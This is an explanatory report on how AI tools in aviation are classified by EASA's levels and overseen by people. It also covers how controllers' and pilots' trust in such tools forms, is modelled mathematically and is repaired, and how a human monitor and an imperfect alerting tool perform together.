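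In EASA's Level 1B cockpit example, the system suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or corrects. At Level 2A, the system lands the aircraft automatically, but the pilot can abandon the landing. At Level 2B, a virtual co-pilot discusses the division of work in ordinary language. In the descent example, also Level 2B, the pilot normally leaves the throttles alone but must be able to take them over, because supervised operation requires it. In the Level 3A example, there is no pilot on board, and one operator watches a fleet of drones and ends a flight when an alert requires it.

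### What the 2026 proposal adds

In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said the proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be present only remotely or not at all.

The scale also has a new Level 0. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) described it as automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user interaction or link to decision-making. A program that sorts recordings of past conflicts for a control centre's statistics would probably qualify.

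*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online guide to the proposal's opening chapters, says the proposal includes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person. EASA intends both to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. The guide uses "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B, whereas the 2024 paper uses the term for all of Level 2.

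Delegated oversight depends heavily on the overseer being independent of the tool it monitors. An overseer that received the same route data as the conflict-detection tool would have missed the same pair of aircraft when the data stopped. A separate feed and a different prediction method would help, although two teams that share an assumption can build the same gap into both systems. It is also debatable whether software that monitors other software counts as human oversight, however well it works.

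### One conflict at every level

Two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet and 480 knots, one eastbound and one northbound, on routes that cross. The eastbound flight will reach the crossing point in eight minutes, when the northbound one will be three nautical miles short of it. Unless somebody intervenes, they will pass about two miles apart instead of the required five. The controller could send the northbound flight down 1,000 feet. Slowing it by 30 knots immediately would also work, but would leave them only 5.1 miles apart.

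The table applies EASA's definitions to this conflict. The Level 0 row comes from the 2026 proposal. The data link carries text messages between the ground and the cockpit.

| Level | Who notices | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Controller's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controller | Controller | Controller, by radio | Nothing to override | Full |
| 1A | AI highlights the pair, controller judges | Controller | Controller, by radio | Controller can ignore the highlight | Full |
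| 1B | AI | Controller, helped by the AI's list of options | Controller, by radio | Controller can reject every option | Full |
| 2A | AI | Controller, or the AI under the controller's direction | AI, by data link | Controller, for every decision and action | Full |
| 2B | Either | Whoever holds this conflict at the time | Whoever holds it | Controller, for every action | Partial |
| 3A | AI | AI | AI | Controller, after an alert | Limited |
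| 3B | AI | AI | AI | No controller | Not applicable |

Whether a tool is at Level 1B or 2A can depend on which software sends the controller's instruction. If the controller chooses a descent and the AI sends it, the tool is at Level 2A, because EASA includes at that level any AI that carries out a course of action, even one the user chose. If an ordinary data-link program sends the same message, the tool may stay at Level 1B, because EASA classifies only machine-learning systems and excludes tasks that other software performs. The 2024 paper leaves the boundary unclear, because its overview has users carrying out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action at that level.

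The column on overriding also doesn't show how much time a controller has to override. Steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, approval and veto, would both fit Level 2A. A controller who must approve the descent can wait until satisfied before sending it, but one who has 20 seconds to veto it may be talking to another aircraft the whole time. Once the crew has started to descend, overriding means working out a new clearance that accounts for the traffic at 34,000 feet.

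At Level 2B, dividing the tasks can cause problems even when the AI and the controller each make reasonable decisions and keep to their own tasks. Suppose the AI handles crossing conflicts while the controller handles requests to avoid a storm. The AI slows the northbound flight, which secures the 5.1 miles of separation. The controller then approves a detour that adds two miles to the eastbound flight's route before the crossing. That flight now arrives later, and the gap shrinks to less than four miles.

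The flight crew can also refuse a clearance, whatever the system's level, so even with a Level 3B system on the ground, people remain in the joint system as long as airliners carry pilots. But the crew knows far less than a controller about the surrounding traffic, so its power to refuse is a weak safeguard against a badly chosen clearance.

The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. In the *Automation roadmap* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, the human at level 1 is an "enhanced decision-maker" who chooses among all the feasible options. At level 2 the human is a director who accepts or improves the solution that the automation calculates. At level 3 the human is a supervisor who assigns the work, for instance by deciding which aircraft the automation will guide, and at level 4 a safeguarder who oversees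 a system that otherwise runs by itself. In EASA's scheme, by contrast, the human at level 3 waits for an alert or is absent. The partnership aims to reach its own level 2 across Europe by 2035 and level 4 in some phases of flight by 2045.

### Dependence between tasks

In both the descent and the detour, different agents perform two tasks, and each task changes the conditions for the other. A level does not record such links. JDA Solutions' *PSU Aeronautical Professor points the ODYSSEY to an AI system* reports that the engineer Amy Pritchett considers a system of interdependent members harder to design than one of independent parts, and calls designing such a system the challenge of the age for work on people and autonomous machines. Several groups have developed methods for doing so.

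Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues call their approach coactive design. The designer lists the tasks and the abilities each one needs, then rates every team member both as the performer of the task and as a helper. A performer may be able to do the whole task, do it but not reliably, contribute only with assistance, or not do it at all. A helper may be indispensable, may make the work more reliable or efficient, or may be unable to help. Wherever help is necessary or useful, the designer must provide a way to give it.

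The resulting requirements are observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each member can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. With the crossing airliners, the controller needs to see that the AI has chosen a change of speed and that this leaves only a tenth of a mile to spare. The AI needs to receive the proposed detour before the controller approves it. The AI should also announce any change to its solution, and the controller should be able to tell it to separate this pair by height.

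This gives engineers specific features to build, which a level of automation cannot do. But the ratings depend on judgement, and a table of them does not show whether the controller will have time to use the features when six pairs of aircraft need attention at once.

Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson's Joint Control Framework puts more weight on time. It sorts the moments on the timeline described earlier into six levels of abstraction. In the crossing example, the lowest level is physical and covers the movement of the aircraft and the radio call. The next four levels are the particular implementation (the northbound flight descends to 34,000 feet), the generic solution (separate them by height), the values at stake (a wider margin against extra fuel) and the intended effect (the pair stays safely apart). The highest level is the frame, which is the kind of situation the controller takes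 this to be.

This kind of analysis can expose a gap that a list of tasks would miss. The AI may decide how to carry out a plan within seconds, while the controller takes ten minutes to work out whether the storm requires a different plan for the whole sector. If the display shows only clearances, the controller cannot tell that the AI is still treating the afternoon as normal.

SafeTeam covers both methods and offers a simpler procedure for non-specialists, who break the existing job down into goals and tasks, allocate the tasks, and then look for risks in the proposed design. The project's researchers hope to deliver 80% of the results of a full study for 20% of the cost. They refined the procedure on two of the project's own cases, which is limited evidence that it will work as well elsewhere.

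Pritchett, Karen Feigh, Martijn IJtsma and their colleagues use computer models to simulate work. The models include the actions a job requires, the time each action takes, and the information it uses and changes. The researchers assign the actions to people and machines and run the simulation. When one team member needs information that another has, the model adds an exchange between them. When a machine has authority over an action but a person is responsible for the result, the model adds a monitoring task for that person. The output shows who was busy at each moment, who interrupted whom, and who had to wait.

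Some invented figures show why these additions matter. Suppose a controller needs 60 seconds to handle a conflict by hand: 10 to spot it, 20 to choose a solution, 20 to give the clearance and hear it read back, and 10 to check that it has worked. An AI that takes over everything except the final check appears to save 50 seconds. But a controller who is responsible for the result must also read the AI's solution (10 seconds), compare it with the other traffic (20) and see that the crew has accepted it (5). With the final check, that takes 45 seconds, so the AI saves only 15. At 12 conflicts an hour, it saves three minutes instead of ten. If the controller also has to enter each storm detour into the AI, at 10 seconds apiece, 18 detours an hour cancel the saving.

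Such a count is only as accurate as its assumptions about behaviour. The model assumes that the controller fully checks every solution, but a real controller who has seen the AI resolve 200 conflicts correctly may glance at the next solution for only two seconds. The hour's workload would then look much lighter than the simulation predicts, and the checks would be less useful.

### The dispute over levels

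Critics of levels object that a single number discards this kind of detail. Kaliardos uses the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE as an example. They draw on steering, controlling speed, and responding to objects and events. Each of these three functions has a normal and a fallback mode, may include a judgement about whether conditions are suitable, and involves both deciding and acting. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 24, functional states. If either a person or a machine could handle each state, there would be nearly 17 million combinations. Most would make no sense in a real car, but six levels are still very few.

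FAA specialists examine an aircraft's functions, which may number in the hundreds, in detail, along with their effects on one another. Kaliardos reports that the specialists do not use levels of automation to approve designs. Some airlines tried to write levels into their cockpit policies, and many operators had to revise those policies to match what crews did. Kaliardos worries most about levels that set requirements. An advisory committee on drones had recently proposed coarse levels that seemed likely to determine pilots' qualifications and the equipment on board. An FAA safety framework starts from the type of task instead. It has different approval criteria for automation that controls the aircraft, such as an autothrottle, and automation that handles information, such as a fuel calculation.

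Kaliardos also distrusts the language of teams. Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer cannot give "situation awareness" as the function of a cockpit display without explaining what the pilot will be aware of, and for what purpose. EASA distinguishes Level 2A from Level 2B partly by "shared situation awareness". It acknowledges that an AI has only a representation of the situation, but says it keeps the phrase for ease of reading. A developer would still have to specify which data the human and the AI share, how current the data are, and what happens when their pictures of the situation differ.

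IFATCA, the controllers' federation, thinks such scales treat full automation as the goal, citing one from SESAR as an example. It would drop levels and taxonomies and replace the word "automation" with "technology". Controllers have some reason to read the SESAR scale as a timetable, because the partnership has attached dates to its steps. But a scale does not in itself require full automation, and most tools could stay permanently at the level that suits them.

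In a general note, EASA distinguishes its AI levels from levels of automation, which can change between phases of a flight or after a fault. An AI level is static and reflects the highest capability the tool offers. A developer in doubt must assume the higher level. A conflict tool that recommends solutions during the day but sends clearances by itself in one night-time mode is therefore Level 2A at all times. The level gives all branches of aviation a common reference and, together with how serious a failure would be, determines how much assurance work the developer has to do.

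That is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. A regulator has to scale its demands across very different products, and a coarse label that errs on the high side can help it do this. EASA also asks for much of the detail Kaliardos wants. Developers have to break the system down into functions and describe who does which tasks in each scenario, including scenarios where the AI performs badly.

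The coarseness of the levels still matters because a tool's level affects how much evidence its developer has to produce. The approval and veto versions of the conflict tool share a level, although the veto version gives the controller much less time to catch a mistake. A developer may also be tempted to have conventional software send the clearance to keep the tool at Level 1B, even if this doesn't change the controller's work. EASA could reduce both problems by also asking how long the user has to intervene and what the user must know to do so.

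Levels help the professions by making vague demands precise. IFATCA's working group wrote in 2026 that any AI output must reach controllers as information. Read strictly, this would permit nothing above Level 1. The European and international airline pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, want humans to keep full control in all operations (*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, 2025). EASA gives the user full authority up to Level 2A and partial authority at Level 2B, so the pilots' position would allow an automatic landing that the crew can abandon, but not a virtual co-pilot with authority of its own. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's goal for 2045 is a system that runs by itself in some phases of flight while a controller stands by, which goes beyond what either profession has said it would accept.

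## How trust in a tool forms and changes

EASA's levels define what a controller or pilot may do with an AI tool, but they don't predict how that person will use it. A controller with full authority can approve every clearance the AI proposes without reading it, and a crew can leave an approved assistant switched off for the whole flight. Trust partly explains this behaviour, and much of the research on trust builds on a review by two engineers.

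*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as one step in a sequence. What people learn about a tool shapes their beliefs, the beliefs produce an attitude (trust), the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to an action (reliance). A person can trust a tool without relying on it. For example, a controller may trust a conflict-detection tool that has been right all week and plan to work from its list in the next busy spell, but then be too occupied with radio calls to look at it.

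### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the tool does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Take an assistant that predicts how much fuel an airliner will have at landing. A pilot may trust it because its last 50 forecasts were close, because it uses the latest winds and the aircraft's own fuel flow, or because the manufacturer designed it for this kind of decision. A pilot who knows the process also knows when to be careful. If the assistant doesn't account for a holding pattern near the destination, its forecast will be too high, and the pilot could not learn this from 50 good forecasts on days without holding.

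Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and ends in something like faith, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read what the automation was for began with faith in it, and its dependability and predictability came to matter later. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on the information people have and does not develop through a fixed series of stages. A controller on the first day with a new tool, for example, has a briefing but no track record. Lee and See also note that trust based on several grounds is steadier than trust based on one. Trust in learned models is therefore likely to be less steady, since users can seldom follow the process and have to rely on the track record.

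People also compare the tool with themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding the way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Experience with automation, however, seems to increase trust. The human-factors researcher Victor Riley found that pilots trusted automation more than students did and left more tasks to it, so results from students may not apply to pilots.

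### Right on average, wrong in a storm

Lee and See distinguish two kinds of poorly calibrated trust: overtrust, which exceeds the tool's capability and can lead to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of it and can lead to disuse. A controller whose trust is well calibrated overall can still overtrust the tool in some situations and distrust it in others.

A hypothetical tool predicts how close pairs of aircraft will pass. In fair weather, 882 of its 900 predictions are right, or 98%. In thunderstorms, when crews ask at short notice to turn around clouds, 68 of 100 are right. Overall, 950 of 1,000 are right, so a controller who always expects 95% accuracy is correct on average. During a storm, however, this controller expects one error in 20 predictions, but almost one in three is wrong. In fair weather, the controller trusts the tool slightly too little and may spend time on checks that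 find nothing.

In Lee and See's terms, the controller's trust has low temporal specificity because it reflects the tool's long-run record and does not follow changes over time or between situations. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between parts of a tool, for example if a controller trusts the predictions for aircraft in level flight but doubts those for climbing aircraft, whose rate of climb depends on a weight the controller doesn't know. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. It is low if the controller's expectation falls only from 96% on a clear day to 92% in a storm when the true difference is 30 points.

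### Lee and Moray's time-series model

How much a fault lowers trust depends on its predictability as well as its size. In the experiments Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large, constant error, which people could learn to work around. Early experience also had a lasting effect. Trust held up better when a tool started out reliable and got worse than when it started out poor and improved, which is a reason not to give controllers an unfinished version. Some studies found a level of reliability below which trust fell steeply, but their estimates of that level ranged from 60% to 90%.

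In 1992 John Lee, the same Lee, and Neville Moray published a model of how trust changes over time. They fitted it to people running a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant, who rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation, which one can rearrange as:

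T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

T is trust, t is the trial number, P is the system's performance, F is the occurrence of a fault and a is random disturbance. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The three φ terms set how much the previous trial affects current trust.

Suppose trust has settled at 8, φ₁ is 0.6, and a fault in a single trial lowers it by 2 points. Leaving out the other terms, trust is 6 in that trial and then 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 in the next three. The fault's effect on trust fades over several trials, which researchers call inertia.

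*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) extended the approach from trust to behaviour, using the same kind of plant. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. The fit is good, and a further experiment with different faults supported the model, but none of the data came from aviation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the 1992 trust equation simply sums the effects without a stated reason. The equation also implies that a given fault reduces trust by as much on the last day as on the first.

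### Gao and Lee's model of switching

People often use a tool fully or not at all, so their reliance can jump while their trust changes gradually. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) explains the jump with a threshold. In decision field theory, a psychological account of choice, a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a decision.

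In their model, a person holds one belief about how capable the tool is and another about how well they could do the job by hand. At each step, trust moves part of the way towards the belief about the tool:

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief about the tool + random variation

Self-confidence moves towards the belief about manual control in the same way. The person's preference for the tool is trust minus self-confidence. When this preference rises above a threshold, θ, they switch the tool on, and when it falls below −θ, they switch it off. Between the two thresholds, they leave the tool as it is.

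This example uses Gao and Lee's settings, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, without the random variation. A controller's trust in a tool starts at 0.9, and self-confidence stays at 0.6. A fault lowers the controller's belief about the tool to 0.2. Over the next three steps, trust falls to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.29, and the preference for the tool (trust minus self-confidence) falls to −0.05, −0.22 and −0.31. The controller stops using the tool at the third step, when the preference drops below −0.27. If engineers repair the tool and the controller's belief returns to 0.9, trust takes five steps to reach 0.88, where the preference passes 0.27 and the controller starts using the tool again.

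This recovery depends on the controller being able to see the tool working while not relying on it. Gao and Lee give the example of radar, which controllers can see working even when they do not accept its information. An autothrottle gives no evidence of its ability while the pilot moves the throttles by hand. In the model, the user's belief then drifts back towards its starting point, whatever the tool can now do. A pilot who was sceptical from the start may leave a repaired autothrottle off permanently. Lee and See suggest that this difficulty is one reason trust did not fully recover in some experiments after the automation improved.

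Gao and Lee compared their model with the behaviour of 24 people running a later version of the juice plant. Some heard continuous sounds linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Across four combinations of sound and fault order, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance. Most people spent each four-minute trial entirely in one mode, and the model could not reproduce this without its threshold. With a threshold of zero, the fit fell to 6%. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these same data. The percentages therefore show that the model can describe how people ran a juice plant, but they are weak evidence that it would predict how a flight crew behaves.

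### Counting successes and failures

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) wanted to predict an individual's trust from a tool's record, without asking the person after every task. They started from three earlier findings: present trust depends on past trust, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles with experience.

Their model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution, a/(a + b). Each success by the tool adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. Suppose a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. The table compares a new user with an experienced one, both starting with trust of 0.80.

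| Event | New user: a, b | Trust | Experienced user: a, b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 2 | 0.80 | 80, 20 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8, 5 | 0.62 | 80, 23 | 0.78 |
| Six successes after it | 14, 5 | 0.74 | 86, 23 | 0.79 |
| Twelve successes after it | 20, 5 | 0.80 | 92, 23 | 0.80 |

One failure lowers the new user's trust by 18 points and the experienced user's by two. Yet both need 12 successes to return to 0.80, because the failure adds 3 to b, and at that level it takes 12 additions to a to balance them. A success instead of the failure would have raised the new user's trust only to 9/11, or 0.82.

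With these weights, trust eventually settles at r/[r + 3(1 − r)], where r is the tool's reliability. A tool that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.75, and one that is right 95% of the time with 0.86. Trust in an imperfect tool therefore settles below the tool's success rate. A controller has reason to give missed conflicts more weight if they do far more harm than correct predictions do good.

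Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people with an average age of 24. The participants steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' images for threats, with help from a detector set to be 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the researchers estimated starting values from the other 38, then gave the model the person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that. The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's type of model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a rival Bayesian model. Guo and Yang had changed both of the other models to use only the detector's record, which put them at a disadvantage.

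The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25, but a controller in heavy traffic could hardly give ratings at the faster rate. The drone task is closer to aviation than a juice plant is, but the participants were laboratory volunteers with an hour's experience. What they learned about the detector may be a poor guide to how professionals learn about a tool they use for years.

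Most participants' trust followed the model's pattern, but some participants' trust swung widely, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found three types among 130 participants working with a threat detector. Sorting people into types may work better than fitting a separate model to each person. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), models fitted to individuals matched their original data too closely and did worse on new data than models of groups with similar responses.

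The counting model also assumes that the user sees at once whether the tool succeeded, which is often untrue in air traffic control. When a controller follows advice to keep two aircraft apart, nobody finds out whether the aircraft would have come too close without it. Similarly, a crew that diverts because an assistant forecasts a closed runway doesn't learn whether the runway closed unless somebody checks later.

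### What controllers know about their tools

In *Trustworthy AI*, Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield (2025) describe an ethnographic study of trust in working control centres. They observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, is developing AI agents with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

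Controllers work in a watch, a group that shares the same shift pattern, and they get to know one another's style. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield report that a controller working with a familiar and experienced colleague may leave more unsaid when arranging to hand over an aircraft, and may use shortcuts that save time and fuel. The same controller is more cautious with a newly qualified colleague and spells out intentions. Trust in the institution sets a minimum, because a controller who has never worked with the newcomer can still trust the training and checks that qualified them for the sector.

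Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others. One recalled a tool that flagged many possible conflicts whenever the controller wanted to climb an aircraft. At least half of them were never conflicts, the controller said, and the skill lay in weeding those out. Another considered about 90% of a tool's output to be "spot on" but had been "caught out" in certain situations and watched for them. Procter and Rouncefield call these areas of higher and lower trust "trust contours". The controllers had learned when to trust a tool partly from their own mistakes and partly from colleagues, and different watches used the same equipment in different ways.

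When controllers doubt a tool, they draw on what they know about how it works and compare its output with that of other tools. For example, a controller who knows that the conflict-detection function works from the clearances controllers have issued has a reason to check the radar when a crew seems not to be flying its clearance. Comparing outputs helps less if the tools share a data feed. Controllers are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

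According to a controller quoted by Procter in an article that Stuff, a South African technology site, republished in 2026, controllers were nervous when automatic conflict alerts arrived. They soon learned that the predictions were right "98% of the time, or whatever they are", and learned in which few situations the alerts were wrong. The controllers Procter spoke to were cautiously optimistic about AI agents, though one wanted an agent to show why its suggestion was a good idea.

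Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as its users can recognise its weaknesses. The fieldwork makes this plausible, but it does not show how accurate the controllers' knowledge was. The 90% and 98% figures are impressions that the researchers did not compare with the tools' logs. A watch can also pass on knowledge only of weaknesses that someone has already encountered.

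Controllers built up this knowledge over years of using tools whose weak spots mostly stayed the same. If a developer retrains an AI agent every few months, a weakness that controllers have learned to avoid may disappear and another may appear elsewhere. Controllers would then need to know, before their next shift, what had changed. Procter and Rouncefield ask for training in an agent's limits, continuous monitoring and displays that help controllers adjust their trust as they work. They foresee either the controller supervising the agent or the agent advising the controller, and these two arrangements would give controllers very different chances to learn an agent's weaknesses.

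### What a single score leaves out

The juice-plant equation and the Beta model both describe trust in a tool as one number. Reducing a controller's answer in the UK study to one number would have lost most of what was useful. A designer can't tell from a score of 0.9 whether the controller distrusts the tool slightly in all situations or completely when aircraft are climbing. The designer also can't tell whether the trust comes from experience, an understanding of the method or a colleague's recommendation.

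A mathematical model of trust doesn't have to reduce it to a single number. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Makoto Itoh and Kenji Tanaka in which trust is a function of the tool's operating conditions. Trust is 1 where the user considers the tool dependable, 0 where they consider it undependable, and between 0 and 1 where they can't predict what it will do. The usual single rating is then the average over all conditions.

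The Beta model could keep separate counts in the same way. With the weights used above, long experience of the storm-prone tool would bring trust to 0.94 in fair weather and 0.41 in thunderstorms. A single count for all weather would settle at 0.86, which is far too high for thunderstorms.

Separate counts need more data, though. Five functions, four kinds of weather and three levels of traffic make 60 combinations, and controllers most need guidance in the rare ones, which would have the least data. Somebody must also choose the categories in advance. The controllers in the UK study found out for themselves which situations mattered, and their categories may not match anything the software records.

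*TIP* (2023), a model of teams with several people and robots, extends the Beta approach so that one person's trust in a robot also changes when a teammate reports theirs. It assumes that teammates are truthful and report their trust as a single value, which would cover a controller who says "I don't think much of it". To use a conditional warning such as "watch it when they climb late", the model would need separate counts for that condition.

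These replies answer much of the objection, but a practical difficulty remains. Each addition gives researchers more quantities to estimate from people who are busy controlling traffic or flying. A simple score may be enough to show that trust in a tool is falling across a control centre, but managers would still have to ask controllers where it goes wrong before deciding what to fix.

### Asking, watching and tracking the eyes

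Most studies of trust in air traffic control have used questionnaires, according to *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems*, a review by Zhong, Goh and Woo. A common one, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index, asks controllers to rate their overall trust in a tool and qualities such as its reliability, predictability and understandability. It is easy to give, but critics object that it misses the influence of personality and personal history. Researchers also tend to give questionnaires at the end of a session, so the answers may not show a fall in trust that lasted ten minutes. Asking more often means interrupting people, which changes their work.

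People's trust ratings do not always match a tool's quality. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave participants a conflict-detection aid that was right every time, and they still did not rate their trust in it highly. The participants may have doubted that the aid would stay accurate, and a few hours without an error would not be enough to prove them wrong.

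Behaviour is easier to record during work. A computer can log how often a controller accepts a recommendation or how long a crew leaves an assistant switched on. But these logs measure reliance, which depends on workload, lack of time and self-confidence as well as trust. A controller who accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations may trust the tool, or may have reached the same solution independently each time. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way. They typically change how trustworthy the tool is and count how often people follow it. Such a test can show whether people follow a good tool more than a bad one, but it can't by itself show that trust is the cause.

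How closely people monitor a tool also suggests how much they trust it. In Lee's experiments, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Zhong and colleagues report similar results from other studies, in which operators looked at the underlying data less when automation was doing the task, and even less when the automation was more reliable. Eye trackers can record this monitoring without researchers having to question operators. Guo and Yang describe work by Yidu Lu and Nadine Sarter, who inferred trust from how long people's eyes rested on one spot and how far their gaze travelled.

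Gaze changes quickly and is hard to interpret. A controller who stops looking at the radar track behind a warning may trust the warning, may have dismissed it, or may be dealing with something more urgent. Guo and Yang also warn that the sensors can be intrusive and pick up noise. Measures of brain activity are even further from use in a control room. Zhong and colleagues found only six notable studies that used scalp electrodes to study trust in the five years before their review, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the meaning of such signals depends heavily on the task.

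The measures work best together, in a test where the researchers know how good the tool is in each condition. Suppose controllers use the tool that is less accurate in storms in a simulator, first in clear weather and then in a storm. If they check the radar more often in the storm and also say they expect more errors, their trust has probably changed. If they accept fewer recommendations but report the same trust, something else may explain the drop, such as the crews' requests to turn. A short interview would show whether they knew which predictions to doubt.

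### Repairing trust after a failure

The review *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) distinguishes design that prevents a loss of trust from repairing trust after it has been damaged. In both cases the aim is an appropriate level of trust, which may be lower than before. In the earlier example, the controller was right to stop trusting the conflict list after it froze. Restoring that trust before anyone had dealt with the missing data feed would have been dangerous.

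The simplest way to repair trust is to fix the tool and wait, but this can be slow. If the controller sees four checkable predictions in a shift, the 12 successes in the Beta example take three shifts. If the failure concerned thunderstorms and the controller sees two checkable storm predictions a month, they take six months. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody uses the tool. One remedy is to run the repaired tool in the background, with its predictions on a separate screen, so that controllers can compare them with what happens and decide when to use it again.

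Trust can recover sooner when users are told what went wrong. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that trust recovers even if a fault persists, once they understand it and learn to allow for it. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) cites a study of automated vehicles in which problems inside the system, such as a failed sensor, changed trust more than outside causes such as roadworks. A crew that knows an assistant's forecast was wrong because an airport closed without notice has less reason to doubt the next forecast than a crew that suspects the software. But explanations can mislead users if they make a poor recommendation sound convincing.

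Changing the display can help more than explaining the fault. If the conflict list makes stale data obvious, controllers can trust it when the data are fresh and ignore it when they are not, which gives their trust the temporal specificity that Lee and See recommend. Training can also let controllers and pilots experience the tool's known weaknesses in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless.

Trust can also rise without any improvement in the tool. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the effect. Guo and Yang suggest that a robot could detect an unexpected fall in its owner's trust and try to win it back. In a cockpit or control room, such a feature would first need an independent check of the tool's recent performance. If the tool has become less reliable,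 the feature should report the decline to the crew or controller without trying to restore their trust.

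## How well a person and an imperfect tool perform together

A controller can have a fair idea of how good a conflict-detection tool is and still act on too many of its alerts, or too few. How well they perform together depends on how accurate the tool is, what the controller can see without it, and how the controller combines the two sources of information. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated this as a problem in signal detection, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. They describe people on flight decks and in control rooms as alerted monitors. An automated system tracks a process and alerts the person when the readings meet a preset rule. The person then looks at the evidence and decides whether anything is wrong.

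### Two detectors in series

The tool and its user are then two detectors, one after the other. Suppose both have to sort pairs of aircraft into real conflicts, which would come too close if nobody acted, and harmless pairs. A detector's hit rate is the share of real conflicts it responds to, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs it responds to. The base rate is the share of all pairs that are real conflicts.

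Each detector in effect reduces its information about a pair to one number, the strength of the evidence for a conflict. Real conflicts tend to produce higher numbers than harmless pairs, but the two ranges overlap. The threshold is the value above which the detector responds. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average for real conflicts and the average for harmless pairs, in standard deviations. If both sets of numbers follow bell curves of the same width, then

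d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A detector with a negative c responds readily, and one with a positive c holds back. A tool with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of zero. Its developer can move the threshold at will, but raising d′ takes better data or a better method of prediction.

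### When most alerts are false

If 10 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are real conflicts, this tool gives on average 9.5 true alerts (95% of 10) and 49.5 false ones (5% of 990). Only 16% of its 59 alerts are true, although it sorts 95% of the pairs correctly. Harmless pairs outnumber conflicts 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the conflicts do.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a hit rate of 95%, the tool gives about five false alerts per 1,000 pairs, and 66% of all alerts are true. This requires a d′ of 4.22. If the developer lowers the false-alarm rate only by raising the threshold, the hit rate falls to 76%, and the tool misses 2.4 conflicts per 1,000 pairs instead of 0.5.

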